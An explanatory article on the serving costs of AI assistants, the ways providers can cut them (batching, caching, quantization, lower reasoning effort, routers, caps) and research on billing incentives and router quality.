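# Inference costs and reduced effort in deployed AI assistants

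## What an answer costs to produce and how that cost can be cut

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers requests by running a large language model, a program that predicts text using billions of stored numbers called parameters. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, pays to train the model before anyone uses it, then pays again for every answer, because chips in a data centre have to run the model each time somebody sends a message. The expense of producing answers is called the serving cost, or inference cost, and unlike most software costs it rises with every use.

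Providers can cut the cost of producing an answer in many ways. Some don't change the answer. Others give the user a smaller model, less reasoning or a task that stops early, and users of several assistants have suspected providers of doing this without telling them. This suspicion combines three questions: whether quality fell, whether cost was the reason, and whether the provider told its users. Evidence on one often doesn't answer the others, and judging any of it requires knowing what providers spend money on when they produce an answer.

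### From request to reply

Language models process text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word. A request usually contains far more tokens than the user typed, because the software around the model (the harness) adds its own instructions, the earlier conversation and any files. The server handles the request in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the server runs the model over all the input tokens at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as inherently parallel and therefore often limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. For each token, the model also computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that later steps will need. The server stores these in the KV cache.

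In the next phase, decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. Each step adds the newest token's keys and values to the cache and reads the whole cache to predict the next token. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 steps, and none can start before the previous one has finished. Each step involves little arithmetic. Most of the time is spent moving parameters and cache from memory to the chip's arithmetic units, which sit idle while they wait, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *AlignedServe* (2026), a design for a serving system, cites an estimate that prefill can cost as little as 1/200 of decode when a server handles only a few requests together.

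Servers therefore handle many together. The parameters are the same for everyone, so a chip can fetch them once and advance hundreds of users' replies by one token each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, short texts on a single chip:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can read per second and C the operations it can perform per second. The first expression is the time spent reading the parameters, divided among the requests in the batch. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which the chip has to do separately for each request.

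Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on a chip that can read 3.2 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. Reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A lone user would occupy the chip for the full 5 milliseconds per token. With about 310 users in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the cost per token has fallen by a factor of about 310. A larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the cost per token further.

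Older systems had to assemble a batch of requests and wait for the slowest one to finish. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes modern servers as using continuous batching, in which a request joins the batch when it arrives and leaves when it is done.

Erdil's simple formula leaves out the KV cache, which matters for long texts. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't spread the work of reading it across users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that at long context the cache can be about as large as the model's parameters, or larger. A token near the end of a long conversation therefore costs more to produce than one near the beginning, even on a busy, well-run server.

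### Why reasoning and agents dominate the bill

Before they answer, many current models work through the problem in text made up of reasoning tokens, which the user often never sees. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per request. OpenAI does not show them but bills them as output.

A worked example gives a sense of proportion. In Anthropic's *Pricing* the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, a model for demanding work, is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a request has 2,000 input tokens, 8,000 reasoning tokens and an answer of 500 tokens. The input costs $0.008, the answer $0.010 and the reasoning $0.160, which makes $0.178 in all. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens instead, the total is $0.058, a saving of two thirds on an answer that may look the same length. Other savings on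 the same request are easy to compute from the same price list:

| Change to the request | Cost at list price |
|---|---|
| None (8,000 reasoning tokens) | $0.178 |
| Reasoning cut to 2,000 tokens | $0.058 |
| Answer cut from 500 to 250 tokens | $0.173 |
| All input already in the cache | $0.170 |
| Same tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model | $0.089 |
| Same tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest | $0.004 |

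List prices differ from the provider's costs. Erdil compared his model with the prices of companies that host Llama 3, an open model, and found mark-ups that appeared to be less than double the rent of the chips. Those hosts compete to sell an identical product. The mark-up on a closed model like Opus could be quite different, and outsiders know neither the model's size nor how full its batches are. Prices also hide some differences in cost. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, and subscribers pay a monthly fee instead of a price per token. The table therefore gives a fair idea of which savings are large and which are small, but it is a poor guide to how much any of them is worth to Anthropic.

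With agents, more of the cost shifts from output to input. An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it reads a file or runs a program, then uses the result to decide on the next step. At every step, the software running the loop sends the model the whole history again. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.55 million input tokens across all the steps. At $4 per million, that input costs $10.20, before any charge for output.

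*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models on 500 real software problems. Agent runs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost. The paper also found considerable waste. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often, and accuracy stopped rising at intermediate cost. Computation and quality are therefore only loosely related, and a provider can sometimes reduce an agent's work without losing anything useful.

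### Savings that leave the answer alone

Most of the $10.20 in that example is avoidable. If the server keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier steps, it needs to process only the new text. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes such reuse across the rounds of a session. Anthropic passes part of the saving on to customers. For Opus 5.5, it charges $5 per million tokens to write text into the cache and $0.20 to read it back. The input for the 50 steps then costs about $0.99, roughly a tenth of the price without caching. Agents reread so much text that cache reads still add up, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes them as a large share of the cost of long agent work.

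Caching in this form does not reduce quality, since the model uses the same intermediate results it would otherwise recompute. The user may notice that the reply starts sooner. However, stored results take up scarce memory, so providers discard them after a while (Anthropic sells storage for five minutes or an hour), and a user who returns to a long session after a longer break may trigger the full computation again.

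Better batching also should not make answers worse, though it can change a word here and there by altering the rounding in the arithmetic. It can, however, make responses slower. Anthropic's prices reflect this tradeoff. Developers who can wait for their results pay half the standard price, and those who want output up to 2.5 times faster pay double.

### Savings that can change the answer

The most direct way to cut the cost is to use a smaller model. Both halves of Erdil's formula include N, the number of parameters, so halving N roughly halves the cost at any batch size. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated medical research, an attempt cost $4.14 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.26 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's price per token was a fifth of Opus's, and the rest of the saving came from Haiku reading a quarter as many tokens and generating half as many. A user whose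 request goes to a smaller model would notice faster replies and, on hard questions, more mistakes. On easy questions, the user may see no difference in quality. That is the reason for using a router, software that picks a model for each request, but it can also make it hard for users to tell when the router has picked badly.

Quantization keeps the same model but stores its numbers at lower precision. Going from two bytes per parameter to one halves p, and with it the reading time, and frees memory for more users' caches. Once the batch is full, though, arithmetic is the bottleneck and p drops out of the formula, so any further gain depends on whether the chip calculates faster at low precision. Quantization is the hardest of the methods for a user to notice, because the model's name and manner stay the same and only the error rate may change. Rounding does change the output, but whether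 it does measurable harm depends on how far the provider lowers the precision, and has to be determined by experiment.

The table shows a large saving from lower reasoning effort. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Effort*, describes the effort setting as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget. At a lower setting, the model reasons less and makes fewer and terser tool calls, and Anthropic tells developers to expect some loss of capability. It warns that Haiku 5.5 at the lowest level is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop too early, when an agent's instructions are long. The user gets a faster reply, but it may contain an unverified claim. Some tasks may not suffer, because easy questions need little reasoning and the highest settings often add little.

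The default effort setting matters more than the range of settings available, since many people never change it. Anthropic states in its documentation that Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas earlier Opus models defaulted to high. The lower default does not by itself make Opus 5.5 a worse product, because the model is also different.

Shorter replies also reduce cost, but only slightly for a single question. In the example, halving the answer saves about 3%. The saving is larger in agent work, where each sentence is processed again as input at every later step. A provider can train or instruct the model to be brief. Brevity can improve an explanation, but a user who wanted a complete program is worse off with an outline that has gaps to fill in.

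The harness can also drop or condense older parts of the conversation before sending it to the model. This reduces prefill and shrinks the cache that the model reads for every later token. Removing irrelevant material does no harm and may even help. But if the harness removes an early instruction or the reason for an earlier decision, the assistant repeats itself or contradicts what it did before, and it seems forgetful to the user.

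Caps are a blunter way to limit cost. A cap on output stops generation at a fixed number of tokens, and a cap on steps ends an agent's run whether or not the task is complete. Caps don't affect work that fits within them, but longer work is cut off, sometimes in mid-sentence. Because reasoning counts toward the output cap, OpenAI warns developers that a response can end before any visible text appears, so that they pay for reasoning but get no answer. The API marks such a response as incomplete, but chat users depend on the provider to tell them.

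Usage limits reduce the number of answers a subscriber gets. They lower the quality of those answers only if the product switches to a fallback model, usually a cheaper one, once the allowance runs out. In late 2026, paying users of Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran out of their weekly allowance days early. Musk explained that the cost of serving the product was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High*. Some companies restrict access instead. Meta at first offered its free agent Muse only in the United States because of the computing it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*.

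### What counts as reduced effort

From here on, "reduced effort" means that a product does less computation or delivers less finished work than it did before, or than its provider advertised. Computation means the work of forming an answer, so caching does not count, because it avoids repeating work without taking anything out of the reply. A weak answer does not count either if the product was always that weak and nobody promised better. Reduced effort can leave quality unchanged, as when a model that used to reason for 8,000 tokens now reasons for 2,000 and still gets every answer right.

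With any of these methods, a change can be intended or accidental. The provider may announce it or leave it silent, which means users do not hear about it when it happens. Anthropic's post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three episodes in the company's coding agent from spring 2026 that illustrate both distinctions.

In March Anthropic deliberately lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained why in a dialog inside the product. Later that month it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent no longer had the reasoning behind its actions. Anthropic did not tell users at the time because it did not yet know about the bug. In April the company added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed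 more, and the post mentions no notice to users at the time. Anthropic did not intend the harm this caused, since internal tests had shown no loss. Only later did a broader set of evaluations show a 3% drop on one of them.

Providers almost always say nothing about an accident at first, so silence alone is weak evidence of concealment. A provider can also make a change deliberately without intending the loss of quality that follows, or intend both for a reason other than money. Anthropic said it lowered the default reasoning effort because replies took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Less reasoning shortens the delay and also lowers the serving cost, so it is hard to infer the motive from the change itself.

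## When a provider gains by serving less

How much a provider gains from shorter reasoning depends on how the customer pays. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so each additional token adds to the provider's costs without adding revenue. Customers who pay per token bring in more revenue when the model generates more tokens. Anthropic sells Claude both ways, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes, so it can have a reason to shorten answers for subscribers and lengthen them for customers who pay per token.

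The example request from the previous section costs $0.178 at list price with 8,000 reasoning tokens and $0.058 with 2,000. A $20 monthly fee covers about 112 of the longer requests or 345 of the shorter ones. A subscriber who sends 200 requests a month uses $35.60 worth of service if they are long and $11.60 if they are short. List prices include a mark-up, so the provider breaks even at a higher number of requests. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, the fee covers about 450 long requests or 1,380 short ones. If the customer paid per token instead, the same cut in reasoning would reduce the provider's revenue by $0.12 per request.

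Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, put both incentives into one expression. In their model, the provider's gain from a request is

gain = (p − ρ) × T + α × Q − β × t

Here p is the price per token, ρ the provider's cost per token, T the number of tokens billed, Q the chance that the answer is correct and t the delay. The weight α reflects the value of a correct answer to the provider beyond the payment, because satisfied customers stay and recommend the product. The weight β reflects the provider's loss from delay. When p is higher than ρ, each extra token adds to the provider's gain.

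Gundogan and colleagues study per-token prices, but setting p to zero gives the case of a subscriber who has already paid. Each token then reduces the gain by ρ, and only α gives the provider a reason to let the model reason at all. In the model, accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens r and gradually levels off: Q = D + A(1 − e^(−br)), where D is the accuracy without reasoning, A the most that reasoning can add and b the speed at which the gain levels off. Leaving delay aside, a provider with a flat fee does best at

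r = (1/b) × ln(αAb / ρ)

as long as this is above zero. Doubling the cost of a token therefore lowers the most profitable amount of reasoning by as much as halving the value of a correct answer. The subscriber pays nothing extra for tokens and would want more reasoning, up to the point where the wait becomes too annoying.

In the model, users can also override the default amount of reasoning. Gundogan and colleagues show that the default affects the outcome only if users value the convenience of not changing it, as many subscribers plausibly do. They also assume that users know how accuracy and delay depend on the amount of reasoning, which is much less plausible.

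Per-token billing can lead providers to use too much computation. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 gets $1.40 of value for $0.31 in the cheap mode and $1.80 for $1.25 in the expensive one. The cheap mode is the better deal for the user, but the provider earns $0.06 from it and $0.25 from the expensive one. The provider can choose the expensive mode and still keep the user if its rivals offer an even worse deal.

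In experiments with open models, such a market was up to 19% inefficient, measured by comparing the total benefit to users and providers with the best achievable. The argument holds only if more computation always means more profit per answer, which is false for a flat subscription, and if users have at least a rough idea of the value they get.

Output can get longer without getting better. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen responses. All five substantially increased the billable output but left the answers about as useful for the task.

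### Work that the buyer cannot see

These incentives would matter less if customers could see what they were getting. Economists call it moral hazard when one party takes a costly action that others observe only imperfectly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from adverse selection, where one party hides information before the deal. Selling a weak model as a strong one is adverse selection, while quietly letting a strong model reason less is moral hazard.

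Customers are in a worse position with what economists call credence goods, whose quality they cannot judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still good. A dishonest mechanic can do too little, do unnecessary work or charge for work he never did. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on bills for hidden reasoning, connects this theory to AI services. A flat fee rewards too little reasoning, a price per token rewards padding, and a provider can bill for a better model than it ran.

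Not every answer is a credence good, since programmers can run code and see whether it works. A summary of medical notes is harder to judge, because the reader would have to read the notes to find out what is missing. Even an obvious mistake is weak evidence of reduced effort, because a language model's output is partly random and good models sometimes fail. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) that customers may blame this randomness for a bad answer when the provider used a cheaper model.

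### Billing for a better model than the one that ran

Suppose a reseller charges $0.178 for the example request on Claude Opus 5.5 but runs it on Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which it pays the list price of $0.089. The reseller keeps the difference, and the customer sees the expected model name and a plausible number of tokens. Saig and colleagues ask what a buyer's payment would have to be based on to make this substitution unprofitable.

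In their model, the provider can choose among several language models with different costs per answer. The buyer cannot see which one ran, but an automatic evaluator scores the answer, and both sides know how often each language model gets each score. The buyer promises a payment for each possible score. The provider then picks the language model with the highest expected payment minus cost. If the payment is the same for every score, the provider always picks the cheapest one.

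Suppose a buyer pays only for code that passes its tests. The provider's best model writes passing code 70% of the time, and another model, which costs $0.10 less per task, does so 50% of the time. Using the best model raises the provider's chance of payment by 20 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least $0.50 to cover the extra $0.10. If the gap between the models were only 5 points, the payment would have to be at least $2.

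The main result of Saig and colleagues generalises this. The best payment scheme turns out to be a rescaled version of the best statistical test for telling the expensive model from the cheaper ones by their scores. The buyer need not know the provider's costs, only an upper limit b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. The lowest ceiling on payments that still guarantees the best model is

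b / (1 − R)

where R adds up the test's two error rates in the worst case: how often it mistakes a cheaper model for the best one, and how often it makes the opposite mistake. In the example these are 50% and 30%, so R is 0.8 and the payment is again $0.50.

Saig and colleagues tested this on evaluation data for three sizes of the open model Llama 2 and of its programming version. When the buyer didn't know the exact costs, the expected payment was about 15% higher. The easier of two programming benchmarks required higher payments because the largest model's lead was smaller on it. Substitution is thus most expensive to deter when the cheap model is almost as good, which is also when substitution does the least harm.

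This assumes a buyer who can score answers and set the terms of payment, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can only accept or refuse OpenAI's price. The provider in the model also considers only its profit on the current task, not its reputation.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, extend the problem to a provider that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The buyer pays the provider a share of the result's value. With no share, the provider loses money on any computation. With a low share, it earns more from the cheaper model, and once the share is high enough, it switches to the better one. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, Sreenivas and Larson calculated that the provider would switch at a share of 37%. A simulated provider that learned by trial and error switched at 41%.

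They set the better model's cost themselves, in most cases so that a switching point would exist, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not describe a real market. In some of their other pairings, one model was more profitable at any share. They also assume that the buyer can check quality for free, but the quality of a credence good is difficult to check.

### Overcharging for the right answer

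A provider can also run the right model, deliver its answer unchanged and overstate the number of tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, and the provider could report four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token rewards this. The provider's cost depends on the tokens the model actually generated, so each invented token is nearly all profit.

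Making providers publish how likely the model was to choose each token would help somewhat, because strange ways of splitting words would stand out. The researchers prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can still cheat with a shorter one. The researchers' algorithm splits a few tokens, checks whether the result still looks plausible, and reports the true tokens if it does not.

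They tested the method on a small Llama model with 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. The provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three plausibility rules, and by up to 1.8% and 0.28% under the two stricter ones. The method worked only at settings that make the model's choice of words unusually random. An honest-looking overcharge of 11% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one, at least when customers can see the tokens. When the reasoning is hidden, customers have no text to compare with the bill.

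Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character to remedy this. They prove that when an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, the incentive to misreport disappears only if each token's price is the sum of its characters' prices. Per-character pricing would not stop a provider from making the model wordier. Their analysis considers one customer and one provider and includes no penalty for getting caught. Overcharging by misreporting does not change the answer's quality, so it is billing fraud rather than reduced effort.

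### What holds providers back

A provider that serves poor answers can lose customers, some of whom switch easily. The service OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that users often pay more for better models. It also describes a shift in attention from cost per token to cost per successful outcome. Cheating such customers is risky because many of them measure their results.

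Competition can also work against users. The assistant company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to the cheaper DeepSeek V4 and saved millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). Losing customers this way puts pressure on providers to cut prices, and therefore costs. Artola Velasco and colleagues write that a dishonest newcomer could advertise a lower price per token, overstate the number of tokens used, and earn as much per answer as an honest rival while attracting more customers.

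In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly reset its users' allowances, and the goodwill this earned forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts to its own subscriptions more than once, according to Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*. But subscribers can watch their allowance on a meter and have no similar way to track quality, so competition protects quality less well and might even push a provider to save money by lowering it instead.

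Similarly, a provider's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. In reply to the objection that no provider would take the risk, Artola Velasco and colleagues point to carmakers that falsified emissions data and to the many small AI providers with little reputation to lose. The carmakers' example shows that the threat of scandal sometimes fails to deter cheating, but not how often, and a large AI company has much more to lose than an unknown reseller.

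Poor answers can also cost the provider money directly, because users try again. Suppose a user repeats the example request until it succeeds, and the version with 8,000 reasoning tokens works 90% of the time. Each success then costs the provider about $0.198 on average. The version with 2,000 tokens costs less per success as long as it works more than 29% of the time, so retries are a weak deterrent to deep cuts in reasoning. They are a much stronger deterrent to small savings. Halving the length of the answer saves about 3%, and a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87% would cancel that out.

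The penalty is larger for agents because a failed attempt stays in the history. But users retry only when they notice the mistake, and those who pay per token also pay for the retry.

### Provider finances in 2026

The best public figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The outlet estimates that 85% of revenue was left after serving costs, compared with 12% a year earlier. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, though Hindustan Times reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

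The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. Most of this went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers. But all these activities use the same chips, and the prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". When chips are scarce, the cost of a subscriber's tokens includes the value of whatever else the company could have done with the chips. In the formula for the flat fee, scarcity raises ρ even if the chips get no more expensive.

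A provider looking for savings would naturally start with its subscribers. Megalaa and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take over 40% of the computing that runs its models. At those shares, other customers bring in about six times as much revenue for the same amount of computing. These figures come from the analysts' own model, not company accounts.

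Combining these figures with the prospectus gives a rough idea of whether subscriptions lose money. Subscriptions' 10% share of the half-year's revenue is $1.63 billion, and their 40% share of the serving cost is $0.95 billion. If the two sources count computing in the same way, which is uncertain, subscriptions as a whole still covered their serving cost.

Heavy users may cost a provider more than they pay. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis ran $200 plans up to their limits and found that a month's full use would have cost about $14,000 at list prices on ChatGPT and $8,000 on Claude. The providers' costs would be lower, though these sums are sometimes mistaken for losses. TechSpot reports that SemiAnalysis put the break-even point at 5.7% of maximum use for the ChatGPT plan and 10% for the Claude plan. Both correspond to about $800 of usage at list prices, so the firm evidently assumed that serving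 costs about a quarter of the list price. On that assumption, a subscriber who used everything would have cost OpenAI about $3,500 or Anthropic about $2,000 a month, still many times the fee. OpenAI has since halved the allowance on its $200 plan. Its accounts are not public, so outsiders cannot check how many subscribers come near the limit.

The financial pressure is real, but it is not evidence that any provider secretly reduced the quality of its answers. A company can also raise prices, tighten limits openly or find savings that don't affect the answers. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and it attributes this to lower prices and better efficiency. Heavy subscribers are also unprofitable every week, so their cost alone cannot explain why answers seemed to get worse in one particular week. To explain that, we need a record of what the provider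 changed and when.

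## Experiments on what cheaper serving does to quality

Such a record is easier to judge when we know how much each cost-saving measure can reduce quality. Researchers can test this by asking a system the same questions with and without the measure and comparing the answers. They have most often tested routing, quantization and reduced reasoning effort, and occasionally limits on the number of steps an agent can take.

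Because the researchers make the change themselves, they know what caused any difference in quality, but their results don't show whether a company has made that change to its own product. If an open model does worse at 4 bits, for example, that is no evidence that ChatGPT runs at 4 bits. Most of the experiments also use questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, and many use small open models, so the effect sizes apply only roughly to commercial assistants.

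### How a router chooses a model

Most routers have to choose before any model has answered. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, describe a simple way to do this with two models, a strong one and a weak one. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a query, then compares the estimate with a threshold α:

use the strong model if P(strong model wins) ≥ α, otherwise use the weak one

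A query with an estimate of 0.4 goes to the strong model when α is 0.3 and to the weak one when α is 0.5. A provider can therefore reduce its spending by raising α, which sends more queries to the weak model without changing either model.

Ong and colleagues based the estimate on past comparisons, starting with about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. One of their routers converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives the most weight to votes on similar queries. The estimate is high if people usually preferred the stronger model for those queries.

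The strong model in the main tests was GPT-4 and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much per token. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best router closed half the quality gap between the two by sending 13% of queries to GPT-4. It scored 8.8, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4 alone. On school mathematics problems, closing half the gap required sending 34% of queries to GPT-4, and the score was 75, compared with 86 for GPT-4 alone.

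The paper's best-known figure, a 3.66-fold saving, is relative to random routing that reaches the same quality on MT Bench. At the paper's own prices, the router saved about 86% on MT Bench and 66% on the mathematics problems compared with sending everything to GPT-4, but its accuracy was 11 points lower on the mathematics problems. These results also depended on extra training data. When trained only on votes from Chatbot Arena, all four of the paper's routers did worse than random routing on the mathematics problems.

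An older design, the cascade, gets an answer from a cheap model first and then checks whether it is good enough. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested a cascade on financial headlines, which the system had to classify by whether the price of gold was going up, down or neither. A small scoring model rated the reliability of each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepted an answer from GPT-J, the cheapest model in the cascade, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second cheap model, J1-Large, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. It sent only the remaining headlines to GPT-4.

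This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. Accuracy could improve because the cheaper models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. This happened on about 6% of all the headlines for GPT-J, and on about the same share for J1-Large. The "up to 98%" in the paper's abstract is the largest saving at equal accuracy. But the task allowed only four answers, and Chen and colleagues had trained the scoring model on headlines from the same collection. A general assistant has neither advantage. A cascade also makes users wait for more than one model when the first answer is rejected.

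### Whether routers find the hard questions

Later evaluations have been less favourable, especially on hard questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, tested 12 systems on 8,400 queries. They called a query hard if at most four of 42 models could answer it and easy if at least 20 could. The results for four of the systems were:

| System | Cost per 1,000 queries | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
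|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $14.02 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% | 74.0% |
| Azure-Router (Microsoft) | $0.54 | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% | 68.1% |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $1.67 | 95.3% | 57.9% | 8.7% | 67.3% |
| MIRT-BERT | $0.15 | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% | 66.9% |

Microsoft's router cost 96% less than GPT-5 and was 5.9 points less accurate overall. It was 1.8 points less accurate on easy queries and 9.6 points less accurate on hard ones, where it gave over a third fewer correct answers than GPT-5. MIRT-BERT, an academic router, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on easy queries but gave about three quarters fewer correct answers on hard ones.

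The table doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because each router chose from a different set of models. MIRT-BERT had no access to GPT-5, so it could not have matched GPT-5 on hard queries however well it routed them. GPT-5 appears among the routers because OpenAI's product has a built-in router, but its flat price per token suggests that the researchers tested a single model.

In the same tests, Lu and colleagues heavily reworded 420 of the queries or filled them with typing errors, and the commercial routers and several academic ones often picked a different model. A user who rephrases a question after a poor answer may therefore get a better or worse model by accident.

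A fairer comparison gives every router the same models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for all but one router, using 13 large models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate on average. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy and cost 31.7% less. Several others could not match that accuracy at any price. The exception, OpenRouter's commercial router, chose from OpenRouter's own list of models and scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5.

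Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with an easier baseline. The baseline chose at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, with the odds weighted so that it cost as much as the router. No router beat it, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. The researchers, who work for a company called Fastino Labs, also built their own router, which didn't beat the baseline either.

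One reason is that a good trade-off between cost and accuracy does not require sending the hardest queries to the best model. Wang and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy from using the stronger model as

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities of the strong and the weak model, d is the difficulty of the query, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts ability minus difficulty into a probability of success. If the abilities are 2 and 0, then at a difficulty of 1 the strong model succeeds 73% of the time and the weak one 27%, a gain of 46 points. At a difficulty of 5, they succeed about 5% and 1% of the time, a gain of only 4 points. The gain is also small for very easy queries, which both models nearly always get right.

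A router designed for the most correct answers per dollar will send only moderately hard queries to the strong model and leave the rest, including the hardest, to the weak one. When Wang and colleagues ranked queries by difficulty and sent one fifth of them to the strong model, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with the second-hardest fifth than with the hardest.

Length has a similar effect. Every correct answer counts the same in a benchmark, but long answers cost more, so a router can improve its results by using the expensive model for short answers. Sending that model the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending it the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. Five of the 14 commercial settings tended to give queries with longer expected answers to cheaper models, even though those queries are usually harder. A router can therefore save the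 most money on long, difficult requests by sending them to a model that is too weak for them.

Other routers hardly distinguish between queries. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, ran four open-source routers on 290 tasks, including customer service and web browsing by agents. Three of the routers gave nearly every task to the same price tier. The fourth varied its choice, but the researchers could not detect any benefit over assigning the same mix of models at random. Some of this may be due to the settings they used, since the packages leave several for the user to choose.

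The difficulty in routing seems to be predicting, from the query alone, which model will answer correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with an ideal router that always picks a model with the correct answer if there is one. The best methods scored almost the same as one another and 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ideal. Queries that few models could answer made up between 8.5% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall. The routers had mostly learned which models are better on average. Training with ten times as much data, larger query encoders and more thorough tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

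Some queries may count as hard only because the answer key is wrong. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) presents a question about which biome has cold winters and pine forests as one that both models failed. Both chose taiga, which seems right, but the key lists deciduous forests. Errors like this make every router look worse on hard queries than it is. The paper is still right that when no available model can answer, choosing the small one saves money but gives the user a wrong answer with no warning.

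### How an average can hide the harm

A router can seem harmless overall while making the answers to some requests much worse. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 80% of queries are easy and 20% are hard. A large model gets 96% of the easy queries and 70% of the hard ones right, while a small model gets 95% and 40%. The router sends all the easy queries to the small model, but it also sends a third of the hard ones there by mistake.

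| Queries | Share of all queries | Large model only | With the router | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
| Hard, sent to the large model | 13.3% | 70% | 70% | none |
| Hard, sent to the small model | 6.7% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| All hard queries | 20% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| All queries | 100% | 90.8% | 88.0% | 2.8 points |

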